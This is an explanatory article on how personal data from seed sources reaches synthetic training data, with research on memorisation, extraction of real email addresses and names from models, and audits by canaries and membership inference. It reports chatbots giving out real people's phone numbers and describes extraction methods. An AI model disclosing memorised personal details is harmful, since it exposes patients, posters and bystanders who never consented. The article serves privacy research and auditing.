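# Personal Data and Consent in Synthetic Training Data

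## What is synthetic training data, and whose information goes into it?

Synthetic training data is text, speech or other material that a model, called the generator, produces and that developers use to train models. Most generators work from a seed source, which is real material such as web pages, forum posts, chat logs or recordings of paid speakers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use synthetic data at every stage of training. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the chip company Nvidia that has helped generate about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data (a token is a word or a piece of one).

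Synthetic text is sometimes about nobody real, but often the generator's input includes something that a real person wrote about themselves or someone else, and traces of that person can reach the output. Greco and colleagues warn that synthetic data "should not automatically be treated as private". How much personal information reaches the output depends on the seed source and the generation method.

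### Why developers generate text and still need real seeds

Developers usually turn to synthetic data because real data is scarce. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, note that existing collections already cover most of the crawlable web and that the supply has levelled off, so developers who want more training text have to make it. Cost is another reason. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) estimate that collecting one hour of human speech costs US$100 to 150 or more. They generated speech in three African languages for under 1% of that, excluding fixed costs. In hospitals the motive is mostly privacy. *Measuring the gap* explains that regulation and ethics rules keep most clinical notes away from researchers, and privacy was the objective of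 nine of the 12 studies of generated clinical text in *A review on generative AI models for synthetic medical text*.

Generated text works best when mixed with real text, however. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained hundreds of models on different mixtures of English web pages and generated text. Models trained only on rewritten web pages learned no faster than models trained on the originals. With one third rewritten and two thirds original text, models reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster, at least when the total amount of training text was large. Niklaus and colleagues found a similar pattern. A model trained only on web pages rewritten as tutorials averaged 12.3 points on 12 English benchmarks, compared with 14.3 when half of its training text was original web pages. The developer therefore keeps using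 the originals alongside the rewritten copies, so the people in them gain no privacy from the rewriting.

Synthetic data depends more on real seeds in languages with little text online, because the generator itself has had little of the language to learn from. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) counts 2,144 African languages, of which a major benchmark covers 64 and a regional language model serves 20. Hausa, with about 58 million speakers, has more data than most, but the standard datasets used in *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) contain only 5,716 Hausa training sentences with labels for names and 753 with labels for parts of speech.

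Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much a few real examples improve synthetic training data. They had open models generate short requests to a virtual assistant in 11 languages, trained a small classifier on the results and tested it on real requests. Adding ten real examples per category in the target language to a prompt that already described the category raised the classifier's score from 63 to 74 out of 100 in Welsh and from 72 to 79 in Swahili. In English the gain was less than half a point. The generating models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may depend less on the examples.

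Generated material can still replace some human data. DeRenzi and colleagues report that a Hausa speech recogniser trained on 250 hours of real speech and 250 hours of generated speech did as well as one trained on 500 hours of real speech. For Chichewa, a language with far less data, they found that generated speech cut the error rate by only about 6.5%. Zaghouani (2026) argues in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* that human text must remain the main material for another reason. Generators drift towards the prestige variety of a language, so a dialect collection that includes their output gradually loses the forms that make the dialect distinct.

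### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a nurse in Kano, northern Nigeria, posts in Hausa on a health forum to ask for advice about a patient. The post gives the patient's name, village and diagnosis, and a phone number. A developer in another country collects 50,000 such posts and uses them to seed synthetic dialogues for training a Hausa-language health chatbot. The patient's exposure depends on which of four methods the developer uses.

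### Prompting with real examples

The developer pastes a few real examples into the prompt and asks the generator for more of the same kind. Adjovi and colleagues took five sentences from a labelled dataset, added formatting instructions, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write new labelled sentences, and threw out malformed replies. The procedure yielded only about two usable sentences for Hausa names, so their result on that task is weak evidence. DeRenzi and colleagues used two Hausa sentences and a list of themes.

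Personal details enter through the examples. One of the two sentences in the latter prompt means "I know that I have to help you tomorrow", which identifies nobody. But examples for a model that has to recognise people's names contain names by design. A prompt with five Kano posts could hold five patients' names and phone numbers. The generator may copy them into a dialogue, and if it runs on another company's servers, that company receives them with the prompt even if they never appear in the output. A few seeds can also produce a large dataset. Greco and colleagues report that the Japanese firm NTT DATA expanded 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, or about 300 for each seed.

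Developers can choose seeds that contain less personal information. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* describes prompts that contained only brief phrases from Spanish psychiatric records, which the researchers had already published and had checked by hand for identifying details. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) goes further, using a dictionary of 194,000 entries in ten African languages as its seed source. Dictionary entries contain no patient information, but they also give a generator no examples of how a Hausa-speaking nurse describes a patient.

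### Rewriting or translating real documents

Some generators receive a whole document and return another version of it. To build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, Niklaus and colleagues took pages from a large web collection and had a small model rewrite each one as a table, a tutorial, a maths problem or a list of frequently asked questions, according to an attached instruction. Translation can also produce new versions of a text. Adjovi and colleagues used a translation model to paraphrase sentences by turning each one into English and then back into the original language. They carried the labels over by word position.

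This method exposes people most directly, because a good rewrite or translation keeps the facts of its source. A rewritten Kano post might change the nurse's spelling and tone but keep the name, the village and the diagnosis. An English translation would also make those details readable to more people.

Something close to the Kano case has already happened. Garg, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging reddit data for context-enhanced synthetic health data generation*, used a small Llama model to rewrite each of 2,174 posts from two Reddit forums, one on depression and one on suicide, as a note in a doctor's format. They wanted the notes to stay faithful to the posts. They call the approach privacy-preserving, and it is for hospital patients, because it uses no hospital records. But it doesn't protect the people who wrote the posts, whose accounts of their own distress are the source material.

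### Fine-tuning on private records and sampling

A hospital, or anyone else who holds confidential records, can train an existing model further on those records (fine-tuning) until it produces text in the same style. The holder then prompts the model with an opening phrase or a topic and shares the output in place of the records. Personal details can enter the output through the model's parameters, even if no prompt contains a record, because a model can retain specific passages from its training and later reproduce them (memorisation). If the Kano developer worked this way, a patient's phone number could turn up in a dialogue about someone else.

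Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024) used a closely related method in *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*. They gave the model Pythia-12b the openings of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and kept its continuations as a synthetic email dataset. Pythia-12b's original training data also included Enron emails, so real details could come from both the openings and the model's memory.

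Precautions vary a good deal. The medical review lists a 2023 study that generated French clinical text with GPT-2 and BLOOM, and criticises it for not testing for leakage. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) describes a stricter design that uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) cites memorisation as its reason for not training on real notes at all. It instead generates notes from the typical structure of clinical documents and the rules for medical coding.

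### Generating from invented profiles

The developer can also start from an invented person. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) produced 1.4 million private-looking records, from medical histories to text messages, without giving the generator any real documents. Their program draws a first name from a US Social Security list of baby names and adds attributes such as sex, ethnicity and an event in the person's life. A model then proposes a type of document (such as a therapist's bill) and a social background, writes a draft and revises it up to three times. A revision replaces the earlier draft only if it scores well enough on realism and variety.

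A first name is the only real personal detail included on purpose. A model could still reproduce a real person from its training data or match one by chance, so Kim and colleagues had an AI research tool search the web for 100 of the profiles. It reported three exact matches on name, sex and nationality, but a manual review found that the ages and contact details were quite different. A search for 1,000 profiles with another model found no real people. These searches are good evidence for people with a presence on the web, but weaker evidence for people without one, such as a villager near Kano.

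"Invented" personas also vary in how much information about real people they contain. Nvidia's collection of synthetic personas, which Greco and colleagues describe, draws on census tables and name frequencies, so it uses only statistics about real people. *MatrAIx* (2026) combines statistical profiles with profiles based on biographies, reviews, surveys and self-reports given with consent. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from social media posts and publishes the personas with data on the social network behind the posts. Such a persona is closer to a rewritten document than to an invention, and it can likewise contain the poster's details.

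### The people concerned

A contributor is anyone who writes, speaks, translates or annotates material that becomes a seed. Some contributors know they are contributing. For example, a paid speaker who records sentences for a speech dataset has dealt with the collector and can agree to terms. However, recordings may serve purposes far from the original one. DeRenzi and colleagues trained their voice generators on recorded Bible readings, all by men, so all of their synthetic voices are male.

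Someone whose writing is scraped from the web has had no dealings with whoever collects it. The nurse in Kano wrote for people on the forum, and she may never learn that a developer copied her post. A chatbot user's situation is between hers and the paid speaker's. The user typed the words into a company's product to get an answer, usually under terms of service that cover what the company may do with the conversation, but may not have read those terms.

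A third-party subject is a person whom a contributor describes but who contributed nothing. The patient in the nurse's post is one, and still would be if the nurse had asked a chatbot instead. Third-party subjects are easy to overlook because they appear on no list of authors, users or payees, and generators do not reliably leave them out. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* (Chim, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 420 simulated consultations, each mentioning something private about a relative, friend or colleague that had no bearing on the visit. Six models wrote clinical notes from the transcripts, and all six included some of this information. When the prompt simply requested a note, 7% to 36% of notes contained a leak, depending on the model. When it also told the model to include only what was relevant to the patient's care, 2% to 33%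 did. The researchers chose from the models available in late 2024, and the figures include vague mentions that name nobody. The leaks occurred even though the models, when asked directly whether such sharing was acceptable, answered no in 83% to 100% of cases.

### Terms for the data

Engineers and lawyers use different words for the details in a seed. The legal terms below follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and the examples come from the invented Kano case.

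| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personally identifiable information (PII) | Details that point to one person | The patient's phone number |
| Personal data | Any information relating to an identified or identifiable person; wider than PII | The diagnosis, as long as someone can tell whose it is |
| Quasi-identifier | A detail that identifies someone only in combination with others | The village, which singles out the patient once a reader also knows the age and occupation |
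| Pseudonymised data | Data in which substitutes replace the direct identifiers, but which additional information can link back to people | The posts with "Patient 0417" in place of a name, while the developer keeps the list of names |
| Anonymous data | Data from which nobody can reasonably identify a person; data-protection law does not apply to it | A count of how many of the 50,000 posts mention malaria |

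The additional information that undoes a pseudonym can be public. Akkus and colleagues made a pseudonymised version of the Enron emails by replacing the real names and addresses with made-up ones. The original emails are public, so anyone could match an unchanged sentence to its source and identify the sender.

All of these terms concern individuals, but data sovereignty is a collective claim. It can mean a government's claim to regulate data about its people, including where companies may store and send it. Marivate uses it in the community sense, meaning the claim of a language's speakers to own their linguistic heritage and decide how others may use it. The two claims can diverge in the Kano case because Hausa speakers live in Nigeria, Niger and neighbouring countries, and no single government has authority over them all.

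## How does a person's information get from a seed source into generated text?

Personal details can reach generated text in three ways. The generator can copy them from the seed text in its prompt. It can also reproduce them from its training data, even if the prompt never mentions the person. And if a developer trains a second model on the generated text, that model can repeat the details in its own output.

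Suppose one of the synthetic dialogues in the Kano case contains the patient's real phone number. If the nurse's post was in the prompt, the generator probably copied the number from it, and the developer could have prevented this by deleting the number beforehand. Deleting it wouldn't help if the generator had learned the number from the forum during training. Once the developer publishes the dialogues, other companies' models may learn the number from them, and taking down the forum post won't remove it from those models.

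Researchers know more about personal information leaking from models than about it leaking into synthetic datasets. They typically question a model and count the real details in its answers, rather than in a finished dataset. The two counts can differ, because a model that reveals a phone number under persistent questioning may never write it in 50,000 ordinary dialogues, and a dataset may contain numbers that its generator copied from prompts without having memorised them.

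### Copying from the prompt

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and the text it has written so far, then picks one. Names and numbers tend to recur within a document, so models learn in training that a string from earlier in a text is likely to appear again. A patient's name that appears even once in the seed post therefore becomes a likely name in the dialogue. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the copying stops when the developer removes the post from the prompt.

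Instructions to leave out irrelevant details reduce copying but don't eliminate it, as Chim and colleagues found with clinical notes. Their study is one of the few that examined generated documents. In another, Akkus and colleagues had Pythia-12b continue 2,220 Enron emails by up to 1,000 tokens each. The roughly 2,000 resulting samples contained more than 60,000 name and email address pairs, about 30 per sample, partly because the model imitated the long recipient lists in email headers. The count includes both real and invented pairs, so it doesn't measure how many people the dataset exposed. It also doesn't show which pairs the model copied from its prompts and which it recalled from training.

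### How a model memorises

During training, a model assigns a probability to each token in a passage before seeing that token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual tokens more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the sum of −log *p* over the passage, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual token. A token given a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, and a token given a probability near 0 adds a lot.

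A model can lower its loss on most words by learning general patterns. For example, "fever" is likely to follow "the child has a high" in any medical text. Most of a phone number can't be predicted this way. A Nigerian mobile number has 11 digits, and many people share the first four, which began as a network's prefix. The other seven are effectively random, so a model without specific knowledge has a one in ten million chance of guessing them all. Training can lower the loss on those seven digits only by changing the parameters so that the preceding text leads to that particular number. Memorisation therefore comes from the same procedure that teaches a model grammar and medicine.

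Training on a passage once usually changes a model's parameters only slightly, and later training on other text can reverse the change. Repetition reinforces it, and a model with more parameters has more capacity to keep such details. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered passages of GPT-2's training text, including people's names and contact details, some of which had appeared in only one training document. Their follow-up, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), identified three factors that make reproduction more likely. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as the number of copies in the training data, the size of the model and how much of the original passage the prompt supplies.

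Researchers cannot search a model's parameters for memorised details as they would a document, so they have to draw the details out with prompts, or plant artificial records (canaries) in the training data and look for traces later. A model may have memorised a detail even if the prompts they try fail to draw it out.

### The Enron emails

Much of the evidence on personal details comes from the Enron emails. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released them during its investigation of the company, and Carnegie Mellon University distributes a copy. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) points out that the people whose addresses appear in the emails did not consent to the release. The emails are also part of the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection used to train several open models, including Pythia.

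Researchers use the emails because they can check a model's answers against a public list of real names and addresses. But the collection is unusual in ways that affect the results. It is in English and mostly concerns employees of one American company. It has circulated for about two decades, so the training data of large models probably contains many copies of it, whereas the patient in Kano may appear in a single forum post. Company email addresses also follow conventions, so many are easy to guess.

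### Is it recall or a good guess?

If a prompt contains the name Aisha Bello, a model can produce aisha.bello at a common email provider even if that address was not in its training data. Luo and colleagues argue that researchers have often mistaken such guesses for memorisation.

To separate the two, they measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt. For a target detail *s* and a prompt *p*, the overlap is

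*c*(*s*, *p*) = (length of the longest run of characters that *s* and *p* share) ÷ (length of *s*),

after removing punctuation and capital letters. An overlap of 1 means that the prompt contains the whole answer, and 0 means that it contains none of it. For email addresses they compute the overlap separately for the parts before and after the @ sign and take a weighted average.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. All three had trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages, so the researchers could find real names, email addresses and phone numbers in it and give the models the 100 tokens that came before each one. The largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08% of those tested) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for those it didn't.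 For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate for email addresses was close to zero. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only a digit or two.

Their best evidence comes from 16,826 cases with email addresses that were not in the models' training data. Success rose with overlap almost exactly as it did for addresses that were. If a model completes new addresses as easily as ones it was trained on, a correct completion is not evidence that it memorized the address.

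Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anybody, and sampled 20,000 replies per language for each kind of detail. The largest model produced 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers that matched real ones, under 0.3% of its output in each case. The matching addresses included generic ones that begin with "info" or "service". They conclude that this kind of leakage is negligible.

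That conclusion about memorisation in these models is well supported. It is less reassuring for the owners of the 2,074 phone numbers, who can be called whether a model memorised their number or generated it by chance. A phone number alone does reveal much less than one next to a name and a diagnosis. The models are also small by current standards, and larger ones could behave differently if memorisation grows with size.

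### Training on facts can make private details easier to extract

In an August 2026 study, Zhang and Mireshghallah tested much larger models. They examined whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers widely use to improve reasoning, makes memorised personal details easier to extract when the training questions are unrelated to those details. In this method, a model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt against a known answer, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

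Zhang and Mireshghallah started with three models that had already gone through instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests and decline some of them. They then trained each model on FACTS-Parametric, a public set of 1,052 short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia, many about obscure subjects. The set contains no email addresses, and they describe it as free of PII, but their example question is about a named person's date of birth. The training therefore rewarded models for going from a name to a fact about that person, which the later test also required.

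For the test, they took 200 pairs of names and email addresses from the headers of the Enron emails. They first excluded addresses in any of six common formats, such as firstname.surname, because a model could guess those from the name. As a control, they invented 100 people and gave them Enron addresses that appear nowhere in the collection. They prompted the models with each name and asked for the address, allowing ten tries per question and counting only exact matches. In a separate free-recall test, they asked the models to list any Enron addresses, without naming a person.

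| Model | Addresses recalled out of 200, before training | After | Real addresses in free recall, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

The share recalled by DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three models at 671 billion parameters, rose from 0.155 to 0.370. None of the invented addresses came up, and Zhang and Mireshghallah's curve for Qwen3-8B stays at zero throughout training. In free recall, 82% of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were real both before and after training, so it listed more real addresses without becoming less accurate.

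A greater willingness to answer doesn't explain the result either, at least for DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused 8.78% of requests both before and after. Refusals fell from 86.33% to 81.20% for Qwen3-8B and from 12.88% to 7.30% for Qwen3.5, so willingness may have contributed a little for those two models. Qwen3-8B's scores on a 60-question general-knowledge test showed no lasting decline. A developer who checked only refusals and general ability before release could miss the change.

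The figures after training are close to a worst case because they come from the point in training when each model recalled the most. The link with model size is uncertain. The largest model had the largest absolute increase, but the smallest had the largest relative increase. The three models also differ in design and training data.

Zhang and Mireshghallah say that free recall answers the objection from Luo and colleagues, because the prompt gives no clue to any particular address. This answers a good part of the objection, but the prompt mentions Enron, which supplies the company's domain, and a model that has memorized an employee's name could build the address by convention. The researchers describe removing guessable addresses from the 200 targets, but not from the free-recall count. The invented people are a weak check on such guessing, because their addresses consist of a fragment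 of a name and two digits, which nobody following a convention would guess.

The test by name fills most of this gap. Its prompts contain a name, but the researchers had removed addresses that follow the most common formats. The filter may have missed some regular formats, such as a surname followed by an initial, but these are unlikely to account for the 74 exact matches. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that these models had memorised real addresses.

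The two studies are compatible. Luo and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters for ordinary people's details from the web, while Zhang and Mireshghallah tested models of up to 671 billion parameters for a famous and much-copied collection. Large models can evidently memorise personal details, but a correct answer is evidence of memorisation only if a guess would have been wrong.

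Both studies concern models, and Zhang and Mireshghallah did not generate a dataset, so their results don't show how often an Enron address would appear in synthetic health dialogues, for example. A developer who relies on a privacy test of a generator needs to repeat it if the generator's maker later trains it further, even on harmless questions, because the test applies only to the version tested.

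### Real phone numbers in chatbot answers

In May 2026 several outlets reported that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. The original report, by Eileen Guo in *MIT Technology Review* on 13 May, included the case of a software developer in Israel who began to receive customer-service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. The article drew on ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to a notice from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

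*El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a newer case from Spain, based on an interview with a 39-year-old engineer called Fernando. Between August and October, he received at least eight messages or calls from people trying to reach businesses, including an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a car wash. When he could find out where they had got his number, it was mostly from Gemini Flash and in one case from ChatGPT. The mistake also exposed information about the people contacting him. One woman's name and photograph came with her message asking about treatment for a symptom of menopause.

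These reports show that the harm is real, but they are weak evidence of memorisation, because a chatbot can also find a number through a live web search or make up digits that happen to belong to someone. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026), a reporter describes asking five chatbots for his own number. ChatGPT gave an old number and an old address. Both appeared in a PDF of a public-records request he had made in 2016, and he thinks the chatbot took them from there, which suggests a search. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused, though Gemini named him as the owner of a different number, which he gives out publicly.

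A generator without web access can't make the kind of mistake Novak describes, but it can still invent a phone number or reproduce one from its training data. Telephone companies have assigned a large share of possible numbers in many countries, so an invented one in the right format may well belong to somebody. A developer who publishes dialogues with realistic phone numbers can avoid this by using ranges that regulators reserve for fiction, where these exist.

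### Fine-tuning on private records

Hospitals worry more about fine-tuning on confidential records than about training on web text, because the records are private and the model may be trained on each one many times. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) examined a setup that developers could easily assume is safe. The models were given documents containing names but were trained to write only answers that didn't need the names, such as a patient's follow-up plan.

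The experiments mostly used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and three datasets. Two were German-language datasets from a Munich university hospital, one of 26,306 discharge summaries and the other of 2,553 pathology reports. The third was a synthetic collection of about 30,000 financial documents in seven languages. After fine-tuning, the researchers gave the model the text that came just before a name in a record and checked whether it produced the name.

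Exact recovery was rare. On the discharge summaries, Llama 3.2 1B produced the right name once before fine-tuning and once after. When the researchers also supplied the first letter, it produced the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, but the number of different names stayed at 15. When they counted any name in the dataset, even another patient's, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama went from 945 matches before fine-tuning to 4,803 after, and from 558 different names to 1,236.

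The original Llama model produced 945 matches without ever having read these hospital records, so it must have produced common German names that some patients happened to have. As in the study by Luo and colleagues, a match alone proves little, and the evidence of memorisation is the rise in matches after fine-tuning. Larger models tended to produce more correct names before fine-tuning, but for models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning sometimes lowered the number of names recovered.

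Repetition also mattered less than the earlier work suggests. The number of times a name occurred in the discharge summaries explained under 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more. A developer therefore can't assume that a name is safe because it appears only once, or focus only on the most frequent names.

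A model may also keep details that it no longer outputs. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on name and address pairs from the Enron emails and then on unrelated text, which made the addresses harder to extract. They then fine-tuned the models on a few examples the models had made up. After this, 6 to 21 more addresses out of 100 were recovered from each of six models in the GPT-2, OPT and Qwen3 families. The largest increase was in GPT-2 Medium, from 42 to 63.

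The controls make the result more convincing. The same parameter changes did not help a matching model that had never seen the 100 addresses, which got 13 right both before and after. Those 13 can presumably be guessed from the name. In another test, GPT-2 Medium still recovered about 57 addresses on average, even though the made-up examples concerned different people and contained none of the target addresses.

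The effect became much weaker when Li and colleagues replaced the addresses with pairings that followed no pattern, and it almost vanished in models that had undergone explicit unlearning, which is training to suppress particular information. Phone numbers are more like these pairings than like company addresses, so the patient's number in the Kano case may be harder to recover than these results suggest.

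The generated examples in the experiment did not contain the addresses that the model later revealed, so a filter searching for those addresses would have found nothing. Fine-tuning a model on clean synthetic text can still make it more likely to reveal what it had learned earlier.

### Training a second model on generated text

Akkus and colleagues studied this route directly. They fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the emails that Pythia-12b had generated and then asked for real Enron addresses by name, using 1,000 test emails. The number of successful extractions rose in every model:

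| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on generated emails |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 36 | 52 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 41 | 53 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 48 | 58 |

The increases range from 21% to 44%. Akkus and colleagues conclude that generated data, which many developers use to protect privacy, can make leakage worse. Their explanation is that thousands of generated email headers make the model more likely to reproduce real headers from its original training data.

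Their evidence that leakage increased is stronger than their evidence for that explanation. They counted an answer as correct if it was at least 80% similar to the real address, so the totals include near misses and good guesses. They also chose the training settings that produced the most leakage. By their description, the test emails were the first 1,000 rows of a file, and the seeds were the first 2,220 rows of the same file. Some real addresses may therefore have passed from the seed emails into the generated ones and then into the second model, without that model recalling anything it had memorized earlier.

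One of their controls supports this doubt. They repeated the experiment with OPT, a model that had no Enron emails in its training data, and with a pseudonymised version of the emails. Extraction again stayed level or improved, by about 40% in some cases. Akkus and colleagues take this as confirmation, but a model can't have been reproducing emails that were never in its original training data. It must have learned from the fine-tuning data, either the addresses themselves or the usual way of forming an address from a name. The first possibility would be more worrying for the people in the seeds, because their details would have passed through a synthetic dataset into a new model.

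The comparison is also with models that had no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that generated emails are riskier to train on than real ones.

In a second experiment, Akkus and colleagues used membership inference, a way of estimating whether a given record was in a model's training data. They wrote 75 examples of legal tasks based on American court opinions, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate more like them, and fine-tuned Pythia-6.9b on the results. Before fine-tuning, four membership inference tests scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at recognising opinions from Pythia's original training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning, the best scores were between 0.73 and 0.87. These are again the highest figures from many combinations of settings, and the tests used only 100 opinions from the training data and 100 others. The researchers also presented the opinions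 to the fine-tuned model in a different format, so the fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference.

Other papers disagree about how much memorised data a second model inherits from the first. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) argues that if one model recites its training data, any model trained on its output will be exposed to that data too. The argument is about companies' proprietary training examples, but it applies equally to a phone number. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in distillation, where a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher had memorised 1,955 examples that an ordinarily trained model of the student's kind had not. The student memorised only 18 of them, or 0.9%. The paper also cites earlier research on translation by Dankers and Raunak (2025), in which students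 usually did inherit what their teachers had memorised.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the student models were trained on. In distillation, a student often learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which give it general patterns to imitate. The translation students learned from finished sentences, as does a model trained on a synthetic dataset, so the low 0.9% figure is not a safe estimate for synthetic data.

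How often a detail occurs in the generated text probably matters a lot. A developer may expand each seed into hundreds of examples, as NTT DATA did with its legal seeds. If the generator copies one patient's phone number into all of them, a number that appeared once on a forum appears hundreds of times in the dataset. The early work on memorisation found this kind of repetition dangerous. Removing duplicates may not help, because the dialogues around the number can all be different.

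### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence is in English. Zhang and Mireshghallah make no claim about other languages or populations. Akkus and colleagues also worked with the Enron emails, as did Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues tried one Chinese prompt for having GPT-2 Medium generate its own fine-tuning examples. The gain from fine-tuning disappeared, and they recovered about 42 of 100 addresses, the same as without it. GPT-2 was trained mainly on English text, so this may only mean that it handled the prompt poorly.

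Luo and colleagues have the widest coverage and found no consistent relationship between the amount of training text in a language and leakage. The alphabet had a clearer effect. Models produced more correct email addresses in languages written in Latin script, because names and addresses share the same letters. In other scripts, models completed an address from a person's name only when the name was in Latin letters. The study includes Swahili, for which the largest model reproduced ten email addresses and one phone number, mostly from prompts that already contained much of the answer. It doesn't include Hausa, but most Hausa writers today use Latin letters, so a name in a Hausa post would help a model guess an address as much as an English name does.

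Szep and colleagues compared seven European languages within one set of synthetic financial documents. Their fine-tuned model leaked names more often in English and Spanish than in German, Italian and Swedish, typically by two to four percentage points, with Dutch and French in between. The differences were statistically significant but small, and because the people in the documents were invented, the results may not hold for documents about real people.

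A shortage of Hausa data could lower or raise the risk of memorisation. A generator trained on little Hausa text has had fewer chances to memorise anything from Hausa websites. But a developer with only a few thousand Hausa records may fine-tune on each of them many times, which gives the model more chances to memorise information about the people in them.

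## How is leakage from a synthetic dataset measured?

Before publishing the synthetic dialogues, the developer in the Kano case would want to know whether they reveal anything about the people in the 50,000 posts. It is worth searching the dialogues for names, phone numbers and whole sentences from the posts, but the number of matches can greatly overstate or understate the leakage. Auditors therefore usually compare records that the generator used with similar records that it did not.

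### Why searching for copies is not enough

Searching a synthetic dataset for real people's details can overstate leakage, because generators produce some of those details by chance. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) calls these matches phantom disclosures. To count them, the researchers split a set of real records at random, generate synthetic data from one half, and search the output for rare details from both halves. Any match with the unused half is a phantom. In a finance dataset, 271 of 763 matches with personal details were phantoms. Because the halves were about equal in size, a similar number of the other 492 matches were probably also due to chance.

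The split also allows a statistical test. Suppose the Kano developer generates dialogues from a random half of the posts and finds 400 details in them, each from a different post. If the generator had learned nothing from the posts, about 200 of the details would come from the half it used. In this simple case, the test of Amin and colleagues signals leakage when the number from that half reaches

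*np* + √(½ *n* ln(1/*α*)),

where *n* is the number of matching details, *p* is the share of records used and *α* is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With a 5% risk, the threshold is about 225. The developer would have evidence of leakage if 260 of the 400 details came from the half the generator used, but not if 210 did.

A search for copied text can also miss leakage, because a record can influence the output without any long passage from it appearing there. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, planted artificial 50-word passages in models' training data and examined about 685,000 words of synthetic text from each model. On average, 4.9 of a passage's four-word sequences appeared in the output if the model had trained on the passage, and 4.1 if it hadn't. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared in either case, so a search for copied sentences would have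 found almost nothing. A statistical attack on this kind of text could still do much better than chance at identifying which passages the model had trained on.

Rewriting and translation make exact copies even rarer. If the developer translates the Kano posts into English, a search for the original Hausa sentences will find nothing, even if every diagnosis is still in the dataset. Amin and colleagues also compare the meaning of whole records, which can catch a close paraphrase.

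### How a canary audit works

In a canary audit, the auditor plants artificial records, so there is no doubt about which ones the generator used. For the Kano dialogues, the steps could be:

1. Write 1,000 artificial posts (the canaries) in the same format as the real ones.
2. Choose half of them at random and insert them among the real posts, often several copies of each. Keep the other half out.
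3. Fine-tune the generator on the mixture.
4. Generate the synthetic dialogues with the usual prompts.
5. Give every canary, inserted or held out, a score for how strongly the dialogues suggest that the generator trained on it.
6. Compare the scores of the two halves.

The random choice matters because some canaries resemble typical forum posts more than others do, and will score higher whether or not the generator saw them. Choosing at random spreads these canaries evenly between the halves, so a clear difference in scores must come from the training. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure as the standard way to audit models trained with differential privacy.

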